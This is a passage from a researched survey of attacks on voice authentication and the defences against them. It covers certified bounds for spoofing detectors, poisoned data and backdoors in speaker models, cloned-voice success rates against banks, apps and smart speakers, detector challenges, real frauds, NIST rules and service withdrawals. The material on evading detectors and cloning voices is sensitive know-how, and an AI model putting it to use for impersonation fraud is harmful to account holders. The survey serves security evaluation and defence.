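| XTTSv2 | 92% of samples | 94% | 100% | 1.5% |
| XTTSv2, after retraining | 96% | 96% | 100% | 0.8% |
| F5 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 41.7% |
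| F5, after retraining | 0% | 0% | 30% | 35.3% |

The detector's original training data already included some XTTSv2 speech, which probably explains much of the difference. For F5, the method couldn't certify any samples at an error limit of 10%, even after retraining.

Text-to-speech programs, some using ready-made voices, gave similar results. The limits ranged from 14% for Vosk to 52% for CosyVoice, with 33% for the commercial service ElevenLabs. Retraining lowered the limits to between 6% and 27%. Five of the six retrained results did not meet the paper's very strict standard of certainty, but even the worst leaves only about a 0.4% chance that the limit is too low.

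The F5 result doesn't necessarily mean that the detector misses 40% of clones, because the formula also penalises clones that the detector catches. With *t* = 10, a correctly classified clone with a score of 0.4 still adds 0.37 to the total. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that an overcautious limit can be hard to distinguish from a poor detector. Counting the detector's mistakes would help distinguish them. If it missed 500 of 5,000 random clones, standard statistics would put its true error rate below about 12% with 99.99% confidence.

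Counting failures can't justify extremely low error limits, and it isn't clear that PV-VASM can either. The researchers also tested the detector against ordinary processing, using up to 20,000 random versions of each recording. They report an error limit of 0.001% for 98% of recordings after filtering out high frequencies, for 34% after adding background noise and for 8% after adding room echoes. If one version in 50,000 fooled the detector, the error rate would be twice that limit, yet a sample of 20,000 versions would contain no failures 67% of the time. PV-VASM's calculation relies instead on an estimate of how much the scores vary, which can be wrong if the sample misses rare failures.

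The main limitation for security is that an attacker can choose which clone to submit. Suppose a detector misses exactly 5% of a program's clones, a rate at which PV-VASM might describe it as robust. An attacker with a copy of the detector can generate clones until one passes, which takes 20 attempts on average, and submit only that one. Without a copy, an attacker submitting three random clones would have a 14% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can also switch to a different program or make small, calculated changes to a clone, both of which fall outside the distribution the researchers sampled. A certified radius, by contrast, covers every change up to its limit, including the one most useful to an attacker.

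### Voting against poisoned training data

Certificates can also limit the effect of poisoned training data. A developer divides the recordings among many networks, so that each recording helps train only one, and the networks vote on every decision. A rule fixed in advance must assign each recording, so that adding one can't move any of the others. Each poisoned recording can then change at most one vote.

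Suppose that 101 networks vote on a stranger's login, with 90 refusing and 11 accepting. Each poisoned recording could change at most one refusal to an acceptance. With 39 poisoned recordings, the vote would still be at least 51 to 50 against the stranger, so the login is provably refused however the attacker designed them.

Thirty-nine recordings are about 0.004% of a collection the size of VoxCeleb2. Fortier and colleagues poisoned 0.85% of it for their backdoor, or more than 8,500 recordings. Using more networks would extend the guarantee but leave each with less training data. If the developer kept each speaker's recordings together, a guarantee against an attacker who poisoned 300 speakers, or 5% of the total, would require at least 601 networks in complete agreement. Each would be trained on about ten speakers and would be very inaccurate.

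In speaker verification, the service would also have to store a template from every network for each customer, since embeddings from different networks aren't comparable. It would have to run all the networks at each login.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies random noise to the labels of the training examples instead of the examples themselves. The resulting guarantee covers an attacker who files recordings under the wrong names, but not a backdoor that also adds a click or a tone to the recordings.

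A service can protect enrolment with far fewer resources by voting, which requires each login to match most of the stored recordings. The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker replaces more than half of those recordings or submits blends of two people's voices that match both.

A backdoor in a supplied model is harder to rule out, because the supplier controls the training of every network that votes. Smoothing at login doesn't solve this either, because the trigger usually changes the audio by far more than any certified radius, and a backdoored network may give the attacker's chosen answer on all the noisy copies.

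### Attacks and their guarantees

The table lists the guarantees described here. Those for accept-or-refuse decisions and for enrolment follow from the mathematics, without a test on a working service:

| Attack | Guarantee | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered login audio | The nearest enrolled speaker stays the same within a small radius (Korzh and colleagues); voting could extend this to accept-or-refuse decisions | Changes as loud as those in published attacks |
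| Altered audio played through a loudspeaker | The same, for the sound that reaches the service | Echoes and equipment, which change the sound far more than the radius allows |
| Master voice | None | The recording needn't resemble one that the system refuses |
| Replayed recording | None | The voice is the customer's own |
| Cloned speech | A limit on a spoofing detector's error rate for random clones from one program (Kushnir and colleagues) | Clones chosen or altered to pass, and other programs |
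| Poisoned training data | Voting networks tolerate a fixed number of poisoned recordings | Large-scale poisoning, unless each network learns from very little data |
| Backdoor in a supplied model | None | The supplier controls all the training |
| Enrolment injection | A login must match most of the stored recordings | Replacement of most recordings, and blended voices |

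## Cloned speech and the detectors meant to stop it

An attacker who clones a customer's voice needs a sample of that voice but no knowledge of the service's network. The network accepts the clone because it correctly detects a close match to the customer's voice, whereas an adversarial example exploits the network's mistakes.

A text-to-speech program takes a written sentence and a sample of the victim's voice, and speaks the sentence in that voice. A voice conversion program takes a recording of someone else, perhaps the attacker, and changes the voice to the victim's but keeps the words. Either can produce a random phrase on demand, so asking the speaker to say one doesn't stop a clone.

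A more accurate verifier may be no better at rejecting cloned speech. Training makes it less sensitive to differences between one person's recordings, such as the words, the microphone and the background noise, and may also make it less sensitive to traces of synthesis.

In *Can I Hear Your Face?*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) generated a voice from one photograph of the victim's face, without a voice sample. All eight systems they tested were vulnerable, including those of WeChat and Microsoft Azure.

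### How much speech does a cloner need?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From One Stolen Utterance*, cloned more than 7,000 people. They gave five ready-made programs one recording of each victim, less than 15 seconds long, and did no further tuning. XTTS, ElevenLabs and VALL-E X are text-to-speech programs, while FreeVC and DDDM-VC convert voices. The table shows the share of clones that each verifier accepted:

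| Verifier | XTTS | ElevenLabs | VALL-E X | FreeVC | DDDM-VC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 91.4% | 86.5% | 80.9% | 11.2% | 32.8% |
| ResNet | 96.6% | 87.2% | 79.9% | 11.8% | 38.5% |
| Resemblyzer | 76.9% | 74.2% | 86.4% | 3.9% | 50.0% |
| iFLYTEK (commercial) | 77.2% | 81.1% | 67.9% | 27.2% | 42.0% |

With ten tries per victim, the most successful program got into 97% to 99% of accounts on every verifier.

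The researchers then varied the length of the sample, using 2,418 LibriSpeech speakers:

| Length of the victim's sample | Clones accepted |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 64.6% |
| 10 seconds | 75.6% |
| 15 seconds | 80.1% |
| 20 seconds | 83.6% |
| 30 seconds | 84.6% |

These rates may be slightly high because VALL-E X and DDDM-VC were trained on a dataset derived from LibriSpeech, and that dataset may include speech from some of the victims.

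Noise in the sample made a bigger difference than its length. The verifiers accepted 80% of clones when the sample had a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, but only 22% at 10 decibels. An attacker who records someone in a busy café would probably have to remove noise from the recording before cloning the voice.

Newer programs may need even less speech. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that the clone's similarity to the speaker stopped improving once the sample reached about four seconds. The paper did not measure how often a verifier accepted the clones.

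### Trials on apps and smart speakers

Wang and colleagues also cloned 18 volunteers and played the results through a phone to two apps that check voices as users read out digits. One was WeChat, which allows more than ten attempts. The other belonged to a national bank that the paper doesn't name, and the researchers made three attempts per volunteer with each type of sample:

| App and cloning program | Clones accepted | Victims impersonated |
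|---|---|---|
| WeChat, XTTS | 30.0% | 57.4% within ten tries |
| WeChat, VALL-E X | 24.2% | 80.6% within ten tries |
| Bank, XTTS | 45.4% | 69.5% within three tries |
| Bank, VALL-E X | 31.5% | 66.7% within three tries |

The researchers completed a transfer and a cash withdrawal through the bank's app, but they worked from clean recordings and didn't try to defeat the app's other security checks. The bank acknowledged the weakness and asked them to delay publication by six months. Journalists have run similar tests on banks.

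Repeated tries helped less than expected from the acceptance rates. If each XTTS clone had an independent 30% chance of fooling WeChat, ten tries would succeed against 97% of victims, but they succeeded against only 57%. Clones probably fail repeatedly for some people and pass easily for others.

Smart speakers were easier to fool. XTTS clones played from a metre away passed as the owner and obtained private information in every trial on an Amazon Echo and an Alibaba TmallGenie. They also made purchases in 83% of trials on the Echo and 100% on the TmallGenie. Both companies acknowledged the problem, and Alibaba began working with the researchers on a defence.

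A human agent might not do much better. Thirty volunteers, who knew that some recordings were fake, judged 68% of the ElevenLabs clones and only 69% of the real recordings to be genuine.

### How a spoofing detector works

Developers train a spoofing detector on genuine and fake speech, and it learns whatever differences separate them, which might include an unnatural rhythm, a missing room echo or faint traces of the software that generated the sound wave. The detector gives each recording a score, usually higher for speech that seems human. Many recent detectors use a self-supervised model such as wav2vec 2.0 to extract features, then a smaller network to classify them.

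The service must combine the detector's score with the verifier's. In a cascade, a caller has to pass both checks, each with its own threshold. If the verifier refuses 2% of genuine callers and the detector 3%, and their errors are independent, the cascade refuses 4.9%. Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*.

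Other systems combine the two scores into one and apply a single threshold, as in *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025). This can let through a genuine caller who narrowly fails one check. But simply adding the scores could let an excellent voice match outweigh clear signs of synthesis, so some designers use more complicated formulas. Designers can also train the verifier and detector together, as in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025).

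Cloning programs could instead add an inaudible watermark to everything they produce. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Meta's AudioSeal detector recognised its own watermark almost perfectly but was useless on clones with another watermark or none, so an attacker can evade it by choosing a program that doesn't add a watermark.

### ASVspoof 5

Research groups have compared their detectors in the ASVspoof challenges since 2015. Earlier challenges used studio recordings of about 100 people. The fifth, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), used recordings that almost 2,000 volunteer audiobook readers made on their own equipment. Its main test had about 139,000 genuine recordings and 542,000 fakes, many of them compressed as they might be on a phone line or the internet.

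The fakes came from 16 attacks that were absent from the training and development data. Many of the attacks had been tuned against the organisers' verifier and detectors, and seven included adversarial filters designed to fool one or both. Some were closely related to attacks the teams had seen, though. For example, the development data and the test used different versions of a program called YourTTS.

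Teams could enter with detectors trained only on the challenge's data, or use outside data and pre-trained models. The medians below are calculated from the published results, without the organisers' two baseline detectors:

| Training data | Best equal error rate | Median equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge data only | 8.6% | 23.9% |
| Outside data allowed | 2.6% | 6.7% |

The baselines, RawNet2 and AASIST, had error rates of 36% and 29%. AASIST's error rate on the 2019 challenge was 0.83%. The organisers suggest that the more varied recordings and stronger attacks caused the drop in accuracy. They also trimmed the silence from the start and end of each test recording, which may have lowered accuracy because some older detectors had relied on that silence.

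In a separate track, each team's system had to reject both fakes and genuine recordings of the wrong person. The organisers scored each system by a weighted total of its errors, scaled so that accepting everyone would score 1. A verifier with no detector scored 0.69, and adding AASIST only reduced this to 0.68. The best entry scored 0.08, and all the top entries combined a verifier with a detector.

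Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) later found, in *ASVspoof 5*, that adversarial attacks and compression by neural networks made the detectors less accurate.

### Choosing a threshold before the attack

An equal error rate flatters a detector, because the testers find the threshold after seeing the right answers. A bank has to choose one in advance. The ASVspoof organisers therefore also calculated

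$$\text{cost} = 1.9 \times \text{genuine speech refused} + \text{fake speech accepted}$$

where both errors are shares between 0 and 1. The best detector had a cost of 0.075 at the ideal threshold. At the threshold fixed beforehand, its cost was 1, because it accepted every fake.

This happened because many teams submitted scores between 0 and 1, all above the fixed threshold of −0.64. That threshold was set on a scale that compares how likely a score is for genuine and for fake speech. The rules didn't require teams to use this scale, and converting scores to it is easy. The third-placed team's detection cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138.

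Converted scores can still be unreliable when the speech changes. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building detectors, reports on two detectors whose scores were adjusted on the ASVspoof 5 development data. The better one's cost rose from 0.047 on that data to 0.224 on the test data, and the other's rose from 0.283 to 0.723.

Many of a detector's errors can come from genuine speech. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), a detector caught nearly all the ASVspoof 5 fakes but mistook many genuine test recordings for fakes, apparently because of compression. Training with added noise and echo helped considerably. A bank using such a detector might stop most clones but refuse customers with poor connections.

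### Newer detectors and a newer challenge

Detectors have since improved greatly on the same test. Neural Defend, a company that makes detectors, reports an equal error rate of 0.14% in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026). Its detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks. The company calls its comparison with the challenge entries "contextual" because those teams had to follow rules about training data. They also had to submit their results before the organisers published a list of the attacks.

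High accuracy on one collection may not carry over to another. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an equal error rate of 0.03% on the SpoofCeleb collection and 3.60% on ASVspoof 5. The rate also varied by cloning program, from 0.48% for XTTS to 7.74% for the older YourTTS. XTTS was one of the best programs at fooling verifiers, so a clone can match a voice closely and still be easy to detect.

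*WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the WildSpoof challenge, which uses speech recorded in everyday conditions. Some teams generate fake speech, and others build verifiers that resist it. The entry by Farhadipour and colleagues had an equal error rate of 2.08% on the combined task. Its detector alone reached 0.16% on familiar data but did worse on ASVspoof 5.

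### Making synthetic speech pass both checks

Kassis and Hengartner (2023), in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, argue that detectors often rely on by-products of recording, such as background sound, rather than on anything essential to a human voice. An attacker can alter synthetic speech to resemble an ordinary recording in these respects. If the changes are small, the verifier still matches the speech to the victim and the words remain clear.

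In this black-box attack, the attacker sees only whether the service accepts or refuses. The service asks for a random phrase, expects an answer within seconds and locks the account after a few failures. The attack took about four seconds per attempt and required no practice on the service, but it assumed the attacker had about 15 minutes of the victim's speech, far more than newer cloning programs need.

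One study tested 14 detectors on 474 convincing synthetic recordings of 48 people, taken from the 2019 ASVspoof challenge. Before the recordings were altered, each detector accepted 1.9% to 4.0% of them as genuine. Afterwards, the most resistant detector, based on wav2vec 2.0, accepted 11.6%, and the weakest accepted 65.8%.

They then calculated the chance of passing a detector, a verifier and a check of the spoken words within three or six tries. The table gives a selection, including the highest and lowest results for altered speech:

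| Detector and verifier | Unaltered, 3 tries | Altered, 3 tries | Altered, 6 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCG and x-vector | 5.6% | 91.8% | 99.3% |
| AASIST and Resemblyzer | 5.0% | 40.7% | 64.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 and x-vector | 5.6% | 24.4% | 42.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 and Amazon Connect Voice ID | 4.4% | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| LCNN and Amazon Connect Voice ID | 1.9% | 4.9% | 9.6% |

The paper's headline success rate of 99% is therefore for the weakest combination, and the researchers did not measure it directly. They calculated it from a single-try success rate of about 57%, assuming that each further try had the same independent chance. The later WeChat trial suggests that this assumption can greatly overstate the benefit of repeated tries. The researchers also estimated the chance of passing the word check from only 25 recordings.

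### The trial on Amazon's service

Amazon Connect Voice ID, which verified callers for call centres, accepted 69% of the synthetic recordings before alteration and 65% afterwards. It had no spoofing detector at the time, so the attacker didn't need the alterations. The figures for Voice ID in the table combine its decisions with those of academic detectors.

The researchers set the threshold at the point where their own test gave an equal error rate of 6.45%. A call centre with a stricter setting might have accepted fewer fakes. After they reported their findings, Amazon added a detector, but they left testing it for future work. They contacted companies that sell detectors and received no reply, so the study doesn't show how well commercial detectors work against the attack.

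In another test, the researchers sent the recordings through real phone calls and gave the received audio to eight academic detectors. The phone line weakened the attack on the best detector, wav2vec 2.0, which still accepted 6.0% of the altered recordings, compared with 1.5% of the unaltered ones. The other seven accepted between 22% and 57% of the altered recordings.

A later investigation might still uncover the fraud. Twenty listeners compared pairs of recordings and said the speakers were different in 50% of pairs with an altered recording, 30% of pairs with an unaltered fake, and 18% of pairs with two genuine recordings of one person. The listeners doubted altered speech far more often than genuine speech, although Kassis and Hengartner regard 50% as no better than guessing.

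Simple defences did poorly. Removing silence gave one detector an equal error rate of 24% even without an attack. When the detector ignored high frequencies instead, its error rate without an attack stayed low, but it still accepted 11% of altered recordings. The researchers thought training detectors on noisy, phone-like speech was more promising.

### What a shared test can measure

Challenges such as ASVspoof let researchers compare detectors fairly. Every team scores the same unlabeled recordings, and in the final phase of ASVspoof 5 each team could submit only one set of scores. One track also limits teams to the challenge's own data, so its results reflect the design of the detectors rather than the amount of training data.

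Developers can't train or test a detector on voice-cloning programs that don't exist yet. When Wang and colleagues tested the detector AASIST on their clones, its equal error rate was 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A detector built on wav2vec 2.0 did better, at 16%, but its rate on the 2021 challenge had been 2.85%. Kamel and colleagues describe detectors as largely reactive, since developers improve them after new attacks appear. Kushnir and colleagues calculate limits on a detector's errors, but these too apply only to programs the testers can sample.

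An average over 16 attacks also says little about a patient attacker, who can choose the cloning program that a detector handles worst.

Phone transmission can also change detectors' error rates. The 13 older detectors that Kassis and Hengartner tested had equal error rates of 0.8% to 5.1% on the 2019 challenge, but 8% to 29% on a later version with phone transmission. Developers can prepare for this if they know how the phone line alters speech. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) found that detectors entered in its phone task coped well with transmission, while those in its task on online fakes struggled with speech from unfamiliar collections. ASVspoof 5 includes phone effects, but its recordings are of people reading books aloud rather than talking to a bank.

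The best detector for a bank also depends on how often attacks occur. ASVspoof 5 assumed that one attempt in 20 is fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as refusing a genuine customer. At the same costs, if only one attempt in 10,000 were fake, a detector that refused more than one genuine customer in 1,000 would do more harm than having no detector. A bank might consider a break-in far more costly than ASVspoof 5 assumed and tolerate more wrongly refused customers, so it would have to compare detectors using its own costs and recordings of its own calls.

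## The record of live services: tests, frauds, rules and withdrawals

A bank can compare detectors on its own calls only if it has records of past fraud and of the genuine callers it refused. Banks rarely publish such records, so outsiders learn about live services mainly from reporters who broke into their own accounts, news of thefts, official rules and the notices suppliers post when they close a product.

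### Reporters who broke into their own accounts

In 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons opened an account with HSBC and enrolled in its voice login. His non-identical twin, Joe, then rang the bank and imitated him. HSBC refused Joe seven times and let him in on the eighth attempt, according to Silicon UK.

Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI Generated Voice* describes a test on Lloyds Bank in February 2023. The reporter, Joseph Cox, uploaded about five minutes of his own speech to ElevenLabs, which cloned his voice for free. The bank's automated line rejected several attempts. Cox then had the program read a longer text, which gave the speech a more natural rhythm, and the bank accepted the result. The next month, a journalist used a clone made from four minutes of audio to enter their own account at Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, as Guardian Australia's *AI can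 fool voice recognition used to verify identity by Centrelink* (2023) describes.

| | HSBC, 2017 | Lloyds, 2023 | Centrelink, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Twin's imitation | Clone | Clone |
| Other details needed | Account details and date of birth | Date of birth | Customer reference number |
| What the caller could reach | Balances, recent transactions and transfers between accounts, but no withdrawals | Balances, recent transactions and transfers | Benefit payment details; requests for documents by post, including replacement healthcare cards |
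| Institution's reply | It would review ways to make the system more sensitive | Its layered security gave the right level of protection | It declined to say whether it would change or remove the system |

The other details gave limited protection. A date of birth is often easy to find after years of data breaches. The Centrelink number is harder to get, but people don't guard it like a password, and it appears in letters from the agency and from childcare centres, according to the Guardian Australia report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Fools Voice Recognition Used To Verify Identity By Australian Tax Office* (2023). A relative or former partner might have the letters, the date of birth and plenty of recordings of the person's voice.

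None of the reporters withdrew money, though UPI's *Twin fools HSBC voice recognition security system* reported that HSBC offered Joe Simmons transfers between accounts. Even read-only access is useful to a thief, because someone who knows a customer's balance and latest payments can call that customer and convincingly pose as the bank.

HSBC said in its defence that voice login is very secure but that twins have similar voiceprints, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*. Few customers are at risk from a twin, but the number of attempts allowed is a more general problem. One success in eight tries suggests, very roughly, a one-in-eight chance per try. At that rate, an impostor would get in 66% of the time with eight tries and 33% of the time with three. A lower limit on attempts would therefore have helped and, unlike a higher acceptance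 threshold, would not have made the system refuse more genuine callers on their first attempt.

HSBC had called each customer's voice unique, and Lloyds had compared it to a fingerprint. Both banks, along with the American bank Chase, had advertised that their systems measured 100 or more characteristics of a voice, but that number doesn't show how often a system accepts the wrong person.

These tests prove that entry was possible, but they can't show how often it would succeed, because reporters have little to publish when an attempt fails. The journalists who used clones could also record as much clean speech as they wanted. If they rang from phones the institutions already associated with them, any check on the number or device would have counted in their favour.

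But cloning now needs much less speech than these journalists recorded, and Wang and colleagues have since moved money through a national bank's app.

### Thieves who fooled people

The largest recent theft with a cloned voice was from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which lost €95 million in early 2026, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The theft did not involve a voice login.

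The fraud began on 23 February, according to *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which cites a seizure order from a Milan court. Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to save a foreign deal (Forbes Italia, *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina*, 2026). A caller using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a law firm then confirmed the request. Molesini told his finance department to send the money, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

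Speaker verification in the finance department would not have stopped this fraud, because the chairman himself gave the staff the instruction and even a perfect system would have accepted his voice. A call to Messina or the lawyer on a number Molesini already had would probably have exposed it.

Authorities in China, Portugal and Italy helped recover about €53 million, and about €36 million is still missing. The sources' figures leave some €6 million unexplained. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

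Fraudsters also targeted people in other reported cases. In 2025 they imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which he later got back, Reuters reported. The Australian consumer group CHOICE describes a failed attempt on Dee Madigan, an advertising executive, who received a message from someone posing as her friend Steven Miles, then premier of Queensland. She knew it was a scam and asked the sender to phone her, expecting that to end the matter, but she then received a call in Miles's voice.

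Thieves have good reasons to target people rather than voice logins. An executive can authorise a payment of tens of millions, while a voice login opens one customer's account, often with a limit on payments. A person may also act on an urgent request without checking anything else.

Confirmed thefts in which a cloned voice fooled a bank's speaker verification system are much harder to find. Lloyds told Vice in 2023 that it had not seen synthetic speech used to defraud its customers.

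*Vishing*, a press release from the technology supplier Italtel, cites figures from CERTFin, the Italian financial sector's cybersecurity body. Phone fraud in Italy cost more than €52 million in 2024, in over 38,000 cases, or roughly €1,400 per case. These figures cover phone scams in general and don't show how many used cloned voices. The Fideuram theft alone was nearly twice the 2024 total.

### Why altered audio and poisoned data are missing from the record

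None of these frauds used an adversarial example, a poisoned dataset or a tampered enrolment, and apparently no publicly confirmed theft has. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful one would look like a normal login.

A bank could recognise such an attack later only if it had kept the recording and an investigator suspected the voice check and knew what to look for. Otherwise the bank might refund the customer and record the case as an ordinary account takeover. If investigators recognised one such theft in ten, a bank that had suffered 20 would still have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of having recognised none. With five thefts, the chance would be 59%.

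Poisoned training data would be even harder to trace, because the attacker may have planted it years before the theft in a dataset the bank has never seen.

The absence may also reflect that cloning a voice takes less expertise than altering audio. Thieves may have ignored these attacks without any defence having stopped them, and could turn to them if spoofing detectors made cloning less profitable. Still, the record is evidence against very large losses. If thieves were emptying thousands of accounts this way, banks would probably notice the rise in phone fraud even if they misunderstood its cause.

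### The US standard forbids voice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken the clearest official position. Its current authentication guideline, SP 800-63B-4, is part of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) and replaced the 2020 version in July 2025. It contains this rule: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The rule appears in the section on presentation attacks, in which someone shows a sensor a fake or a copy, such as a photograph of a face.

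The guideline is written for US federal agencies, and banks may ignore it. It still permits other biometrics, under conditions that help to show how much a voice system would have to prove:

| Subject | Condition for other biometrics |
|---|---|
| Second factor | Required: a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or a security key |
| Alternative | Required: a way to log in without biometrics |
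| False acceptance rate | Required: at most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, with one fixed threshold |
| False rejection rate | Recommended: below 5% |
| Fakes accepted in testing | Recommended: below 7% |
| Place of comparison | Recommended: the user's own device |

Voice systems would struggle to meet several of these requirements. At a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, the baseline network tested by Koutsianos and colleagues rejected 27.9% of genuine attempts, although that test was deliberately hard. A fixed threshold would also be hard to set fairly because even the leading networks handled some accents poorly. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, the bank's app accepted between 31.5% and 45.4% of clones, far above the 7% limit.

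A phone call doesn't allow comparison on the user's device, because the bank receives the sound and compares it centrally. NIST prefers local comparison because attacks on a central system can reach a larger scale. An attacker with a cloned voice can call a bank from anywhere, without first having to steal a phone as they would to use its fingerprint reader.

The required false acceptance rate covers only impostors who do not try to imitate anyone. NIST treats resistance to fakes separately, so even a very low rate would not make a voice system acceptable.

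NIST requires a biometric system without a spoofing check to wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt after five failures in a row, and to switch itself off after 50. These limits would have allowed Joe Simmons's eight attempts, with a wait before each of the last three. But NIST also requires the physical authenticator to be present, so a match alone would not have let him in.

### Financial regulators and voice login

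Financial regulators have been less specific. Vice sent a video of its test to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates American financial companies. The agency replied that it would hold companies accountable for poor data security whatever technology they used, but it did not ban or approve voice login.

In October 2026 the European Central Bank asked banks to strengthen their defences against AI-related cyber threats by the end of the month, according to QuiFinanza's *La BCE avverte le banche* (2026). That request covers far more than voice. A fact sheet from the European Securities and Markets Authority, ESMA (2026), mentions voice cloning, but it is written for consumers and advises them to be suspicious of speech that is unnaturally smooth, robotic or free of pauses, faults that better clones may not have.

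The EU's payment rules, known as PSD2, probably affect voice login more. They generally require two independent kinds of proof for an electronic payment, chosen from something the customer knows, has or is. A voice can supply only one of these. Spitch, a company that sells voice biometrics, agrees in Tecnelab's *Biometria vocale Spitch spiega come i dati personali sono tutelati dalla tecnologia* that banks must combine voice with other factors, especially for payments. It adds that the rules also provide for limits on the size of certain phone transactions.

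Storing voices also creates legal risks. In September 2022 lawyers sued a group of US financial institutions, arguing that the institutions' use of voiceprints broke a California privacy law.

### Amazon and Microsoft close their services

Two of the largest technology companies have left the voice authentication business. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, stopped accepting new customers for Amazon Connect Voice ID on 20 May 2025 and announced that existing customers would lose access on 20 May 2026. *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, the AWS documentation for the product, gives the same end date. The announcement's only explanation is that AWS made the decision "after careful consideration".

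Microsoft opened Azure's speaker recognition service for general use in November 2021, but only to customers it approved (Adeogba, 2021, *Announcing General Availability of Speaker Recognition*). It then scheduled the service's retirement for 30 September 2025. The notice in Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* gives no reason. Microsoft kept its other speech services, including text to speech.

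Amazon's advice to its customers suggests that these closures were not a judgement that voice login is insecure, even though researchers had fooled both products. AWS recommended that customers move to Pindrop, another supplier of voice biometrics. *Enhanced Pindrop Integrations Simplify Migration from Amazon Connect Voice ID* (Tevendale, Kamal and Gupta, 2025), which two AWS employees co-wrote, presents new features to help them do so. AWS would be unlikely to help its customers buy voice login elsewhere if it considered the technology hopeless.

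In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, Simon Marchand, a fraud and biometrics consultant, instead blames Amazon, which he says didn't understand voice biometrics and invested too little in it. ValidSoft, a competitor, also argues that the field is best left to specialists, and mentions that Microsoft has announced the end of Nuance Gatekeeper, another voice biometrics product. ValidSoft stands to gain customers from both closures, so its opinion deserves some caution.

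A bank that changes supplier has to make new templates, because templates made with one network don't work with another. It can make them from stored recordings or ask customers to enrol again. Mass re-enrolment would give attackers many opportunities to tamper with enrolments or to enrol in someone else's name, a risk that has received little attention.

### Institutions that kept voice login

Centrelink was still offering voiceprints in March 2026, three years after the Guardian Australia test. According to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, callers without a PIN enter their reference number and repeat a fixed phrase three times, and an officer then confirms the enrolment. Callers may also have to give details from a health card, driving licence, bank account or recent payment. The officer's check is the main barrier to enrolling a voiceprint in someone else's name.

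In 2023, 3.8 million Centrelink clients used voice authentication, which Services Australia uses mostly for practical reasons. The agency's *Making it easier to call us* describes the service as quick and secure, and explains that callers can complete several transactions without speaking to an officer. This saves time for everyone, but it also means nobody is listening who might notice something odd.

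Banks defend voice login as one check among several. Lloyds told Vice that its Voice ID was optional, more secure than questions about personal information, and part of a layered approach. It also said that fraudsters found synthetic voices less attractive than more common methods, that it was deploying countermeasures, and that phone banking fraud had fallen significantly since it introduced Voice ID. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026) reported that in October 2026, a month after news of the Fideuram theft broke, banks were explaining how they contain the risk of improper access.

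A layered system can check whether the call comes from the customer's usual number or through the bank's app on a registered phone. It can also compare a requested payment with the customer's past behaviour and limit what any caller may do by phone. An attacker who passes the voice check with a cloned voice can then do only what the other checks allow.

The layers differ in strength. Scammers can already make a call appear to come from a bank, as Italtel notes, and could use similar methods to make a call to the bank appear to come from a customer. A cryptographic key in the app on a registered phone is much harder to imitate. But a bank that requires this key has less need for voice authentication, and a customer who has lost the phone can't use the key.

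Layers also fail together more often than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose that 1,000 impostors ring a bank that checks both the voice and the caller's number, and that a tenth of them are professionals with good cloning software and a way to fake the number:

| Callers | Pass the voice check | Pass the number check | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 opportunists | 10% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 100 professionals | 80% | 90% | 72 |
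| All 1,000 | 17% | 13.5% | 76.5 |

A bank that knew only the overall rates might multiply 17% by 13.5% and expect 23 impostors to get in. The real number would be more than three times as high, because the callers who can beat one check are mostly the same people who can beat the other. (All the percentages in the table are invented.)

A transaction limit doesn't have this weakness. If the bank limits phone payments to €500 a day, a thief can take no more than that from an account by phone each day, whether they used a clone, an adversarial example or a stolen PIN. In the example, the 76 or 77 successful impostors could take about €38,000 on the first day. The limit inconveniences customers who need to make a large payment, and it doesn't protect the information the reporters reached.

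Monitoring payments can help even when the voice has convinced everyone. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers its chairman had ordered and alerted other banks and the authorities. More than half the money was recovered.

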